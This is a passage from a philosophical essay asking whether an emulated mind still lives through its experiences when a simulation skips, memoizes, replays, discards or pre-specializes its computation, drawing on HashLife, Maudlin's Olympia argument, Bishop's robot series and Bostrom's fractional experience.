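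More recent methods extend this to ordinary word problems. *Sep-Latent* (2026) replaces the written working on a set of school maths problems with an average of 5.4 internal tokens, which aren't words. But matching the original model on familiar problems doesn't make a compressed model equivalent to it. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that early work on removing written steps usually matched the original's accuracy on familiar kinds of problem but didn't test whether the gains carried over to other kinds.

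These experiments measured answers and internal values, not experience. They suggest that anyone who thinks an emulation's intermediate steps matter would have to examine the compressed version's internals, because a compressed network can give the same answers whether it keeps, rearranges or replaces the original's intermediate values.

### Whether a skipped moment is an unlived one

One answer to the djinn is that a moment has to be computed for anyone to experience it. If an emulation skips from breakfast to lunch and arrives remembering a headache in between, no simulated brain ever had that headache.

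This is plausible for a whole morning, but it doesn't follow that a tenth of the moments contain a tenth of the suffering. The number of moments was never a fact about the man, because the djinn, when working step by step, used as many steps as it needed for accuracy. If a programmer halves the length of an emulation's ticks from half a millisecond to a quarter, there are twice as many moments in an hour, but surely the headache doesn't last twice as long. The forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* similarly argues that the states of a digital simulation are already separate, so it is hard to explain why moving them further apart should make a difference.

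More plausibly, an experience needs a process, and a simulation has to compute enough moments to trace it. Suppose a throb of pain lasts a tenth of a second, or 200 ticks. Computing every tenth tick leaves 20 states of each throb, which might be enough. A program that computes every tick for the first tenth of the hour and then jumps to the end computes just as many states, but it might lose nine tenths of the headache. On this view, the djinn should ask how the moments are spaced as well as how many there are.

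Skipping moments is also different from going through them quickly. Pruss (2020), in *timeless flow of consciousness*, imagines a machine of perfectly rigid gears that does all the computation of a brain's whole life with one turn of a crank. Every intermediate state occurs in some gear, and the states still explain one another in order, but they all occur at once. Pruss argues that a computational theory of mind would allow a conscious life of many years to happen this way. Someone could accept this and still think that the djinn's man misses the moments the djinn leaves out.

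### Whether the result carries the experience

Perhaps the skipped moments don't matter because the final state includes every lasting effect they would have had. The simulated man remembers the pain, flinches at the thought of it and will say how long it lasted if asked.

But people can remember things that never happened. In the comments on *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr observes that nobody can prove the universe didn't begin fifteen minutes ago with everyone's memories already in place. If it did, nobody felt the headaches they remember from last year. A memory of pain may itself be unpleasant, but that unpleasantness occurs at the time of remembering.

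A better defence is that a program can't produce the right memory without computing what happened. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Paul Durham makes a digital copy of himself, jumps its mental state forward by ten seconds, and only then computes the states in between, in reverse order. Egan later conceded that the jump would almost certainly be impossible. If the program has to go through the ten seconds in some form to compute how they end, the copy may live through them during that calculation. This defence would preserve the experience, but it would place it in the computation rather than the result.

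The djinn's shortcut is harder to explain in this way, since it reaches a later state without passing through the earlier ones. The djinn wonders whether the suffering happened while it was calculating the energy states. That seems unlikely, because the energy states depend on the forces acting within the man and his surroundings, not on the condition he starts in. The same calculation would work for a version of him who spends the day extremely happy, with only the numbers attached to the energy states changed. If choosing those numbers were enough to create the suffering, the djinn could torment the man without computing any later moment. It could also make him happy by imagining different numbers, and it is horrified when it does so by accident.

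### Whether only moments with effects count

Someone might instead say that a moment matters only if it affects something else in the mind. In Engelken's network, a neuron's voltage doesn't affect other neurons until the neuron fires, so a program can skip the voltages between signals without losing any of the neurons' effects on each other. This view also explains why adding idle instructions wouldn't prolong a headache. Wolfram Science's *Computational compression* describes a model of time in which, similarly, any amount of underlying computation can take place between two successive moments of perceived time.

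Whether a moment has effects depends on which program we consider, though. In the original emulation, each voltage helps determine the next, so every tick has effects. By that standard, even the harmless jumps between signals remove moments that count. But a skipped tick never happens in the rewritten program, so it has no effects there, and skipping a whole morning loses nothing if we judge by that program.

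The best fix is probably to choose the parts of the mind in advance and count the effects they have on one another. If the parts are neurons, a program may skip the time between spikes but not the spikes themselves. An organizational functionalist could accept this rule, because the neurons still influence one another in the same pattern. Real brains would allow less skipping than Engelken's network, because some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours without firing.

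Compression makes it hard to keep the choice of parts fixed. *HashLife and Permutation City* (2016), a blog post by a long-time AI researcher, describes a hypothetical in which engineers replace an emulation piece by piece. They start with functions they understand well, such as the retina's early processing of images, then replace larger and larger regions with efficient black boxes, while the emulation continues to act like the same person. If a whole region counts as one part, the influences among its neurons are internal details, and a compressed version can leave them out. Eventually the entire mind is a single part with inputs and outputs, so there are no effects between parts to preserve.

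Someone could be fairly confident about each replacement and still have doubts about the finished program. If ten replacements each had an independent 95 percent chance of preserving the experience, the chance that all ten did would be only about 60 percent.

The blog post ends with a mind that runs mostly from stored results, and a reader suggests that much of the activity he thinks of as consciousness would happen while those results were being computed. The same could be true of distillation. To teach a small model how an emulation behaves when its head hurts, engineers would need examples, and the obvious way to get them is to run the original with a headache many times. Producing the compressed version might therefore require thousands of headaches, even if that version felt nothing itself.

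## A mind in the Game of Life run from remembered results

A mind that runs mostly from stored results relies on memoization, an ordinary programming technique. *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time* (Rokicki 2006), an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, illustrates it with the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A program that finds the thirtieth number by first working out the two before it, and finds each of those in the same way, performs 832,039 additions because it keeps recalculating the same numbers. If it stores each number the first time it calculates it, it needs only 28 additions.

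Rokicki then applies memoization to the Game of Life, a simulated world simple enough for us to see exactly which steps disappear.

### Building a computer in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive in the next generation if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. The starting pattern and these rules determine every later generation.

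The rules are enough to build a computer. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid, so a stream of gliders can carry a signal, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Some collisions destroy both gliders, and people have used such collisions to build logic gates and memory. Any program can run on enough gates and memory, so in principle an emulation could run in the Game of Life. *HashLife* (Erickson, 2024) shows one pattern that prints prime numbers and another that plays Tetris. The Tetris machine fills a rectangle of about 2.9 million by 10.3 million cells. An emulation would need a far larger pattern, which would also have to include the emulation's body and surroundings.

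### How HashLife works

The obvious way to run Life is to update every cell in every generation. Gosper's *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984) describes an algorithm, now called HashLife, that avoids most of this work.

A cell's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours, so influence travels at most one cell per generation. This limit makes it possible to reuse remembered results. A 4-by-4 block determines its central 2-by-2 square one generation later, whatever lies outside the block. More generally, a block 2^k cells wide determines its central square, 2^(k−1) cells wide, 2^(k−2) generations later.

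HashLife divides the grid into square blocks, then repeatedly divides each block into four quadrants, down to single cells. It stores identical blocks only once. A block's record gives the locations of the records for its four quadrants instead of listing its cells. An empty square 2^32 (more than four billion) cells wide therefore needs only 33 records, one for each size of block.

Each record also has room for the block's result, which is its central half at the later generation. Suppose k = 10, so the block is 1,024 cells wide, and the block is new to the program. The program takes nine overlapping 512-wide blocks from it: the four quadrants and five others that straddle the boundaries between them. It advances each by 128 generations, which gives nine 256-wide squares that fit together into one 768-wide square. It then takes four overlapping 512-wide blocks from that square and advances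 each by another 128 generations. This gives four 256-wide squares, which together form the block's 512-wide result, 256 generations after the start.

The program finds each of these thirteen smaller results in the same way, from still smaller blocks, until it reaches blocks 4 cells wide, where it applies Conway's rules directly. It stores every result.

If the same 1,024-wide block appears again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, the program can read the stored result. Computing the central square one generation at a time would take at least 512 × 512 × 256 cell updates, or about 67 million, and about 156 million including the surrounding cells that could influence it.

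The savings depend on how much a pattern repeats itself. Gosper ran a pattern that leaves a regular trail of debris, and once the pattern had settled down, the simulation's speed doubled every two or three minutes. Rokicki ran a pattern called the breeder for a trillion generations in less than a second. For most patterns, though, HashLife starts out slower than a conventional program because it has few results to reuse. Erickson suggests that HashLife's running time is roughly proportional to the amount of novelty in the pattern's future, but leaves open whether anyone can make this precise.

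The mind's gates and wires would repeat the same few operations, so small blocks would recur constantly. But people are hardly ever in exactly the same state twice, so a block that held the whole mind would almost never recur unless someone reran the same day.

HashLife reuses stored results and also skips generations. Before presenting the full algorithm, Rokicki's article describes a version that stores results but advances each block by only one generation at a time. This version reads much of the pattern from memory but still produces every generation. The full version can jump 256 generations or more. If a mind lost experience under HashLife, the cause might be the skipped generations rather than the reuse of stored results.

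### Letting the remembered blocks grow

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this kind of simulation in *Mind Children* (1988) to ask how a mind could lose its consciousness. Hal Finney set out the argument in an August 1999 mailing-list post, *RE: Implementation*. Suppose a conscious program runs on a cellular automaton, a grid that changes by local rules, as Life does. Programmers speed it up with small lookup tables. If a patch of cells matches an entry, the computer updates the whole patch at once, possibly skipping many steps. Otherwise, it computes the update the slow way and may add the result to the table.

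At this scale, the tables look like a harmless optimization. Programmers can keep enlarging the patches until a single entry covers the entire mind. Finney argues that anyone who thinks the original program was conscious but the final table isn't has to say at what point the consciousness would disappear, and whether it would do so gradually or suddenly.

Moravec thought that even a table covering all possible inputs would be as conscious as the program it replaced, as Finney had explained a week earlier. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) argues that if a simulation moves to a machine that runs at a different speed or performs its steps in a scrambled order, its inhabitants carry on as before and only outside observers would notice the change.

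HashLife computes parts of a pattern's history out of order. When Gosper displayed results as the program obtained them, the picture was incomprehensible. Time ran at different speeds in different places and sometimes seemed to run backwards, and a moving pattern could vanish and then reappear in several places at once. An emulation in the grid wouldn't notice the changed order, but as with a compiler, that doesn't show that it would experience as much time as it would without HashLife.

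A block could also contain more than one mind. *HashLife and Permutation City* imagines a city of "HashEms", emulations whose owners use HashLife to save money. If two of them have a predictable conversation, the program can skip it by using a block large enough to contain them both. Eventually the program explicitly computes only the city's dealings with the outside world, and none of the HashEms' daily lives.

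HashLife gets from a tiny block to one large enough to hold a whole mind in few steps, because each size of block is twice as wide as the last. The Tetris machine would fit inside the result of a block 2^25 cells wide, a result that lies 2^23 (about 8.4 million) generations ahead. Reaching that size from a block 4 cells wide takes 23 doublings. A machine for a mind that was a billion times wider would need about 30 more. So if consciousness disappears suddenly as the blocks grow, it must do so at one of about fifty doublings.

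Some of these places are more plausible than others. A block that fits inside one gate can skip only the gate's inner workings, much as a compiler can skip a subtraction inside a neuron. A larger block might contain many simulated neurons and jump far enough ahead to skip the signals between them. An organizational functionalist has good reason to worry from about that point. The boundary would be rough, since a block might contain all of some neurons and only parts of others.

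### One step to the end of the world

Regehr extends the argument to a whole simulated universe. Some universes provably settle into a known steady state, so a program could replace the starting state with the final state in one step. Regehr sees no natural stopping point between HashLife and this single step. He therefore asks whether HashLife is unsuitable for simulating self-aware beings, or whether nobody needs to run the simulation at all.

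Regehr added a note that the sorites paradox captures the problem nicely, after someone told him about it. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing nearly all of them does. Few people conclude that there are no heaps or that a single grain is one. Similarly, we can think that HashLife and the single step might differ in whether they produce experience without finding a sharp boundary between them.

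This answers the demand for an exact point, but it doesn't explain what a gradual loss would be like. A pile of sand can be a borderline heap because "heap" is a loose word, and there is nothing mysterious about the sand. It is harder to understand how somebody could be a borderline case of being in pain.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, offers one way to make sense of this. He considers computers whose parts are increasingly unreliable but which, by luck, still go through all the right states. He argues that it would be arbitrary for experience to stop at one precise level of unreliability, so there may be fractional quantities of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. There would be less of the experience without it being shorter or fainter, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical ones. If growing blocks had the same effect,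 an emulation's headache could still last an hour even though there was less of it.

One of Regehr's readers distinguishes HashLife from the single step by suggesting that a simulation includes an event if someone could retrieve information about it. HashLife passes this test because it can work out what was at any place and time a user asks to see. A program that jumps straight to the final state seems to fail. But if it also kept the starting state, someone could retrieve everything in between by running the simulation in full. The test would then count events that nobody has computed, unless it limits how much work the retrieval may take.

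### Whether reading a moment is living it

Suppose someone runs an emulated mind in the Game of Life through a day that includes an hour-long headache, stores the results, and starts again from the same pattern. The program can now reach the end of the day by looking up a single stored result. Does the emulated mind live through the day again?

The best reason to think that a mind run from remembered results still has experiences is that the mind's current state determines which result HashLife looks up. Lee Corbin (2001), in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, compares three ways to advance a Life board. In an ordinary run, a glider moves because of where it was a moment earlier. With a hashed lookup, the configuration of the whole board determines which entry supplies the next generation. With playback, a mechanical arm lays down stored boards in a fixed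 order, regardless of what is on the current board. Corbin is sure that playback involves no experience, and thinks the dispute depends on whether a hashed lookup is more like playback or more like an ordinary run.

Unlike the mechanical arm, HashLife responds to changes in the board. Suppose someone alters a few cells so that there is a knock at the emulation's door. HashLife finds no entry for the new configuration, so it computes what happens next, and the emulation gets up to answer. The mechanical arm lays down the same board it would have laid down without the knock. If what matters is how a system is disposed to respond, as Chalmers thinks, the hashed lookup is closer to the ordinary run than the arm is.

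However, nobody knocks during the second day, and the computer only reads an entry. If reading the entry counts as living through a day, a faulty program that read it a million times in a second would put the emulation through more than 2,700 years of headaches. It is easier to believe that the emulation lives through the second day if the computer uses Rokicki's intermediate version, which still has to produce every generation of the day from the one before.

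### Counting only the first computation

Others would say that the emulation has its headache while the program computes the results, and that reading them back adds no experience. On this view, if a program reads 90 percent of a day's work from memory and computes only a tenth afresh, the emulation would seem to live through 2.4 hours.

This is reasonable if the stored work is whole stretches of the day, such as 21.6 hours that exactly repeat an earlier run. But in an emulation built from gliders, most of the stored work would probably be the operation of individual gates, spread evenly through the day. No hour would be missing, and the program would still compute how the gates affected one another. Someone could reasonably think that the emulation lived through all 24 hours, though someone who accepts fractional quantities of experience could say that it had 24 hours of experience at a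 tenth of the usual quantity.

Measuring experience by cell updates also gives absurdly low figures when HashLife works well. If a program computed only one in a million of the updates, the emulation's day would count as less than a tenth of a second of experience.

Another problem is that HashLife shares results between different parts of the grid. If two emulations had identical headaches in identical surroundings, only the one whose block the program happened to compute first would feel anything. Gosper points out that a stored block may come from later in simulated time than the block that reuses its result, so an emulation with identical headaches on Monday and Tuesday might feel only Tuesday's.

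The amount of memory would matter too. Rokicki describes how a program can delete records that the current pattern no longer uses. If a block whose record was deleted appeared again, the program would have to recompute its result, so clearing the memory could make the emulation's day longer.

A defender of this view could reply that a block counts only if it is large enough to contain a whole experience, since smaller blocks contain none. This avoids most of these strange results, because such blocks would rarely recur. But it also means that HashLife would rarely shorten a mind's experience, except when someone ran the same events again.

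### Whether a repeated pattern adds anything

It is also possible that repeating a pattern adds no experience, even if the computer computes the day again from scratch instead of reading stored results. Bostrom calls the general view Unification and rejects it in favour of Duplication, which holds that two brains in the same state have two experiences.

If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would cause no additional pain. Bostrom adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, and nobody could ever cause any pain. Your own brain might also stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it entered a series of states that had already occurred in another galaxy.

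Zuboff, the only defender of Unification Bostrom found in the literature, imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons swap matching parts until each brain is made entirely of the other's original parts. Zuboff argues that if you were one of these brains, you would now be at the other end of the table even though you never moved at any point, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

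These arguments concern separate brains, but HashLife doesn't keep identical minds separate, so two identical emulations in identical rooms could share a single record. Bostrom's own account of when one mind becomes two suggests that this sharing matters. He imagines dividing every wire and component of a computer lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line between the halves doesn't create a second computer, but inserting insulation does, because the halves can then respond independently to different inputs. Two emulations that share a record resemble the computer without insulation. Someone could therefore accept Duplication for brains and still count only one experience here, until the rooms differed, for example because somebody knocked on one of the doors, and the program created a separate record.

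Moravec goes further and, like Regehr, thinks simulated worlds already exist as mathematical objects, whether or not a computer runs them. He accepts that, on this view, someone who simulates people in agony is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters. *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* similarly claims that the steps of a Life pattern are "already there" whether or not anyone keeps running it. If so, even switching off the computer wouldn't shorten an emulation's experience.

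### Choosing at random between reading and recomputing

A computer could also mix the two methods. Suppose it has stored an emulation's state at every tick of a day and now runs the day again, tossing a coin before each tick. If the coin lands heads, the computer works out the next state from the current one. If it lands tails, the computer reads the stored state for that tick. The states are the same either way, so nobody could tell from the emulation's behaviour or memories which ticks were computed and which were read from storage.

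If only fresh computation counts, half the ticks count, which suggests that the emulation lives through 12 hours. But each tick lasts half a millisecond, so those hours are split into runs of fresh ticks that last one millisecond on average. If a throb of pain needs a tenth of a second of unbroken fresh computation, the coin has to land heads 200 times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^60. So the emulation might live through 12 hours or feel no pain at all, depending on how much unbroken computation an experience needs.

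A coin toss with no visible effect may still matter this much, because it would have an effect if someone interfered. Suppose an engineer changes the emulation's state just before a tick. A computed tick carries the change forward, whereas a tick read from storage erases it. The two kinds of tick therefore involve different causal relations, even when nobody interferes.

This difference disappears if the computer looks up the next state by the current state instead of by tick number, and computes the next state whenever it finds no match. An engineer's change would then affect later ticks whichever way the coin landed. Organizational functionalists would have much less reason to care about the coin, as long as the computer still produced every tick.

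Bostrom describes a similar case, in which a chance device sometimes disables one of a computer's logic gates but the gate happens to give the right output anyway. He thinks the computer isn't really carrying out the computation at those moments. A tick read by number is similar because the current state doesn't produce the next one, although the stored state is correct by design rather than luck. When the gates themselves are slightly random, he thinks the quantity of experience falls smoothly as they become less reliable. Someone who applied this to the coin could conclude that the emulation has a full day of experience, but in a smaller quantity.

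### Moments that a computer discards and runs again

Time Warp, the method that lets processors run ahead and go back when a late message arrives, raises the opposite problem. Regehr points out that it has no built-in limit on how far back it can go, so a late message could undo years of simulated time. A simulated person might be dead for a while before the program went back and restored him, and he might not die the second time.

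Suppose a late message makes the program discard six hours of an emulation's day and run them again. The program then computes 30 hours for a day that the emulation remembers as 24. If the message doesn't affect the emulation or its surroundings, the same six hours happen twice. If it does, the emulation has lived through six hours that differ from the ones it remembers.

Regehr asks whether the discarded experiences are real and, if not, why not. It is hard to think of a good reason why they wouldn't be. While the program runs a version it will later discard, nothing in the emulation distinguishes that version from one the program will keep. If the discarded experiences weren't real, whether the emulation was in pain at noon could depend on a message that arrived at six o'clock.

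The views about replaying a moment give the following totals, assuming that whole stretches of experience repeat exactly:

| What the computer does | Hours lived if every replay counts | Hours lived if only fresh computation counts | Hours lived if each pattern counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes a day, then reads it back from memory | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Computes a day, then computes it again | 48 | 48 | 24 |
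| Computes a day, but discards six hours and computes them again | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Computes a day, but goes back six hours and reads them from memory | 30 | 24 | 24 |

Regehr also asks whether anyone who avoided Time Warp for moral reasons would have to switch off speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions it will need, runs them early, and discards the results if it guessed wrong. An ordinary processor typically discards only a very short run of instructions. In an emulation with billions of neurons, that would be a tiny part of one tick, so it would matter only if such a small piece of computation could involve pain.

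## A mind cut down to one known history

HashLife skips much of the work on a repeated day, but it still responds correctly if someone alters a cell. If engineers know in advance everything an emulation will see and hear, they can also remove its ability to respond to anything else. Suppose a museum runs the same hour of an emulation's life every morning, with the same headache in the same quiet room. Nobody ever knocks at the door, so the program doesn't need the code for hearing a knock and answering it.

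Programmers call this specialization, or partial evaluation. If they take it far enough, the program becomes a recording of one run.

### From a program to a recording

This small program keeps a score for a headache that gets worse in a noisy room and better in a quiet one:

```
ache = 4
repeat every minute:
    read noise
    if noise > 5:
        ache = ache + 2
    else:
        ache = ache - 1
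    report ache
```

Presumably this program feels nothing, but engineers could cut down an emulation in the same way. Suppose the engineers know the noise levels for the next three minutes will be 8, 2 and 3. The program will report 6, 5 and 4. Not counting the loop's own bookkeeping, it performs four operations each minute: a read, a comparison, an addition or subtraction, and a report.

The engineers first write a separate copy of the loop's instructions for each minute. They delete the subtraction from the first copy and the addition from the other two, because the program won't use them. Next they delete the reads and comparisons, whose results they already know. Finally, they replace the remaining arithmetic with its results.

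| Version | What the computer does in the first minute | Operations in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reads 8, compares it with 5, adds 2 to 4, reports 6 | 12 |
| Unused branches deleted | Reads 8, compares it with 5, adds 2 to 4, reports 6 | 12 |
| Reads and comparisons deleted | Adds 2 to 4, reports 6 | 6 |
| Results stored as constants | Reports 6 | 3 |

Deleting the unused branches removes no steps that the computer took, but the later changes remove some. If the length of an experience were proportional to the number of operations, an hour-long headache would still last an hour without the unused branches. It would last 30 minutes without the reads and comparisons, and 15 minutes as a recording.

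In an emulation, the branches would include each neuron's test of whether its voltage has reached the firing threshold. A neuron that fires on some ticks but not others uses both branches, so to remove the test, the engineers would need a separate copy of the neuron's update for each of the hour's 7.2 million ticks. This would make the program vastly longer but no faster. They could more easily delete the outgoing connections of any neuron that never fires during the hour, since those connections never carry a signal.

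### Maudlin's lazy machine

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked how little a machine could do while still running a conscious program. He used a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a table specifies what the machine writes, where it moves and which state it enters next. Suppose running a certain program on a certain tape produces a toothache.

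Maudlin argues that a believer in conscious programs would want to accept three claims that can't all be true:

- Any machine that runs this program on this tape has the toothache while it does so.
- A system has no experience unless it performs some nontrivial computation.
- Experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time, so an inert object that never interacts with a machine can't affect the machine's experience.

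Maudlin begins with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the program. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. He rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara will visit them. If Klara has to return to a trough, he places another one further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that filling or draining one does the same to the other.

A much simpler machine, Olympia, can now make the same changes to the troughs. An arm moves along the row with a hose, which fills the troughs that Klara would fill, while barriers keep water out of the others. Where Klara would empty a trough, the arm strikes a rod that opens the drain. The arm would do all this whatever the troughs contained, so it processes no information. If experience requires a nontrivial computation, then Olympia has no toothache.

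Maudlin then modifies Olympia so that it can respond to other tapes. He puts a float in each trough, at the height where the water should be when the arm arrives, and latches it in place. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still. Otherwise the float moves and pulls a chain, which removes a wooden block from the gears of a copy of Klara. That copy is waiting in the state Klara would have reached by that step, so it takes over and the arm stops. Olympia needs one copy for every step, and another to continue once the arm reaches the end of the row.

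Olympia now does what the program requires for any tape, so it counts as running the program and should have the toothache. But on the expected tape, none of the copies moves. Only the arm and perhaps the floats move, and they move the same way whether or not the copies are attached. If experience depends only on activity, attaching the copies can't have produced a toothache.

Removing all that clockwork might seem a large change, so Maudlin also describes smaller ones. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy, without touching them. The gears would then jam if a float pulled out a wooden block, so Olympia could no longer handle unexpected tapes. Or the chains could slowly rust until any pull would break them. A computationalist would have to say that the toothache disappears when the rust reaches a certain point, although nothing else about the run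 changes.

Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the objection that the activity does differ because the machine would respond differently to other tapes. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons. The removal changes only what would have happened if the ball had taken another path.

He applies the same reasoning to brains. Suppose scientists record every neuron in a person's brain during two periods, and between the recordings someone cuts a connection that played no part in the activity. The firing is exactly the same both times. It's hard to believe the person was conscious the first time but not the second. This is also a good reason to think our museum could delete the unused connections without changing the length of an hour-long headache.

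Turning the emulation into a recording is different. Klara works out where to go next and consults a map of the troughs, while Olympia's arm relies on rods and barriers positioned by someone who knew what Klara would do. The arm is therefore like the version of the small program that stores its results as constants. Maudlin's argument compares Olympia with and without its idle machinery, and doesn't show that the arm has the same experience as a working Klara. He allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, provided its parts actually affect one another in the right pattern.

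### Bishop's robot

Mark Bishop tries to reduce a working mind to a recording by deleting only unused branches. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) begins with a simple machine from Alan Turing, a wheel that clicks through three positions unless someone applies a brake. With the brake off, the positions over six seconds might be 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A counter that runs from 1 to 6 goes through the same sequence if we label its readings 1 and 4 as "position 1", 2 and 5 as "position 2", and 3 and 6 as "position 3". Hilary Putnam used this kind of labelling to argue that every open physical system, even a rock, implements every machine of this sort that has no inputs.

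If such labels were enough for experience, there would be no fact about how long the experience lasted, because one could divide a second of a rock's existence into enough distinct states to match an hour or a year of an emulation's ticks. Maudlin rules out one way of doing this by requiring every change of state to be a physical activity, so a rock can't change state just by sitting on a table for another minute.

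David Chalmers accepts that a counter can match a machine without inputs, but thinks this shows only that such machines are poor models of a mind. Bishop reports that Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a clock with a dial has all the structure these machines require. A machine with inputs has branches, and a physical system implements it only if the system would also respond correctly to inputs it never receives. The counter has nothing that corresponds to what the wheel would do if someone applied the brake, so it doesn't implement the wheel.

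Bishop replies by imagining a robot that has the same fine-grained organization as a conscious system. It looks at a red square and reports the colour, and its input never changes. Bishop then deletes, one branch at a time, the sequences of states that the robot doesn't enter. Each deletion makes a new robot, and the last one can only go through one fixed sequence. If the first robot experiences bright red and the last one doesn't, the experience must change somewhere in the series. But neighbouring robots differ only in code that neither runs. Bishop finds it implausible that such code could matter, so he concludes that all the robots in the series have the same experience.

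Chalmers objected that the last robot ignores its input, like a clockwork toy. His own argument for organizational invariance, in which chips replace neurons, differs because each chip would respond to any signal as the neuron it replaced would have. Bishop answers with a robot whose camera has come loose, so that the memory holding its picture always contains a red square. This robot also ignores what is in front of it, but its program reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same.

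This answer is weak because the broken camera leaves the program's responses intact. If someone changed the stored picture to a blue square, the robot would say "blue". A person hallucinating red is in a similar position, since her brain can still respond to other signals. The example shows that a mind can still have experiences when it is cut off from the outside world, which few functionalists would deny, but not that it could still have them if its parts stopped responding to one another.

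The series of deletions is more persuasive, because it's hard to see what unused code could contribute. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a talk replying to Bishop, rejects his conclusion that a physicalist can't give weight to what a system would have done. Unused code occupies physical memory, so deleting it changes the system physically. Maudlin likewise accepts that a machine's possible responses depend on its whole physical state. These points allow unused code to matter, but they don't explain why a headache should depend on it.

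Even if every robot in the series has the same experience, Bishop needs another argument to extend that conclusion to a rock. The last robot still performs the same steps as the first, and each state still causes the next through the robot's own circuits. A rock or a counter goes through the sequence only because we label its states that way. A functionalist could therefore accept that Bishop's deletions leave the robot's experience unchanged and still deny that the rock sees red.

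Bishop takes the rock as evidence against functionalism. He thinks that if running a program were enough for experience, experience would be everywhere, which he considers absurd. On his view, if the museum's emulation has a headache, its program can't explain it, so we couldn't work out how long the headache lasts by counting the steps we removed from the program.

### Whether the input has to cause anything

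Some replies to Maudlin deny that Olympia computes. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that a system performs a computation only if its input is an active cause of what it does. The water in the troughs causes Klara to move as it does. But if someone disconnected the floats, Olympia's arm would move the same way on the expected tape even without water. So Olympia isn't computing, and someone who believes programs can be conscious doesn't have to say that it has a toothache.

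Maudlin could point out that the water has an effect even on the expected tape. When the arm releases a latch over a full trough, the water holds the float up, which keeps the arm in control. Barnes would need to explain why this isn't active causation. Still, the water doesn't help determine how the arm fills or empties the next trough, whereas Klara's next move depends on what it has just read.

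Barnes's condition distinguishes between two of the changes to our small program. After the engineers delete the unused branches, the program still reads a noise level of 8, and the 8 still leads to the addition. Once they delete the reads and comparisons, the noise has no effect. An emulation could therefore lose its unused branches and still meet the condition for the whole hour. It would fail Chalmers's stricter condition, because without those branches it can't respond correctly to other noise levels. But Chalmers doesn't have to conclude that the headache is gone, since his principle is only that the same organization is enough for the same experience.

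In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. The distinction matters for Olympia because it would give the same results as Klara on every tape but does something quite different on this one. Someone who thinks experience depends on the actual computation could say that Klara has the toothache and Olympia doesn't, even though both machines have the same table of rules.

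In *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein explains that Maudlin's argument, unlike Putnam's, doesn't depend on the claim that rocks compute everything. Maudlin assumes that suitable conditions about other inputs would rule out rocks, but argues that those conditions create their own problems.

Klein's own solution, published in 2008, changes the account of what it takes to run a program. He thinks whether a computation is happening depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. A system can then run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on others. The idle copies of Klara don't change during the run, so they can't be what makes Olympia compute, and a piece of metal between their gears can't stop Olympia from computing. On this account, deleting the museum's unused code wouldn't change the computation,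 and the headache would still last an hour.

Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's proposal doesn't save computational theories from Maudlin's and Bishop's arguments. People introduced the condition about other inputs to stop rocks from counting as minds, so anyone who relaxes it has to exclude rocks in some other way. Requiring each state to produce the next seems the most promising replacement, because a mind without its unused branches would meet that requirement and a recording wouldn't.

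### Playing back the recording

Some people think a recording would be conscious too. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* describes a computer that simulates a mind and its surroundings, saves the complete state at every step, and later loads the saved states into memory in order, each for as long as it was there the first time. The author tentatively thinks the mind would be conscious again, because the memory goes through the same sequence of states.

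But if only the sequence of states matters, it's unclear why anyone needs to load them, since they are already on the hard disk in order. The author finds it hard to believe that a disk merely storing these states is conscious, but can't say exactly what it lacks. It's also hard to say how long the experience would last. If the museum closed and left the disk in a cupboard for ten years, the headache might last an hour, ten years or no time at all, and nothing happening on the disk would favour one answer over the others.

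The obvious explanation is that one recorded state doesn't produce the next. The author raises the possible difficulty that the computer could also record every transistor's state as it worked out each step, and a larger computer could play all of that back. The new recording would show every stage of the calculation, but it would still be a recording, because each transistor's state would come from the disk and not from the other transistors.

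Maudlin makes the same point about a story by Arnold Zuboff, in which scientists cut the connections between a brain's neurons and attach a cartridge to each one. Each cartridge stimulates its neuron when other neurons would have, and the scientists eventually scatter the neurons across the universe. The pattern of firing stays the same, but each neuron now fires whether or not the others do, so Maudlin thinks a computationalist can reasonably deny that the program is still running. This gives the museum's engineers a reason to think their recording feels nothing, even if it plays for an hour at the original speed.

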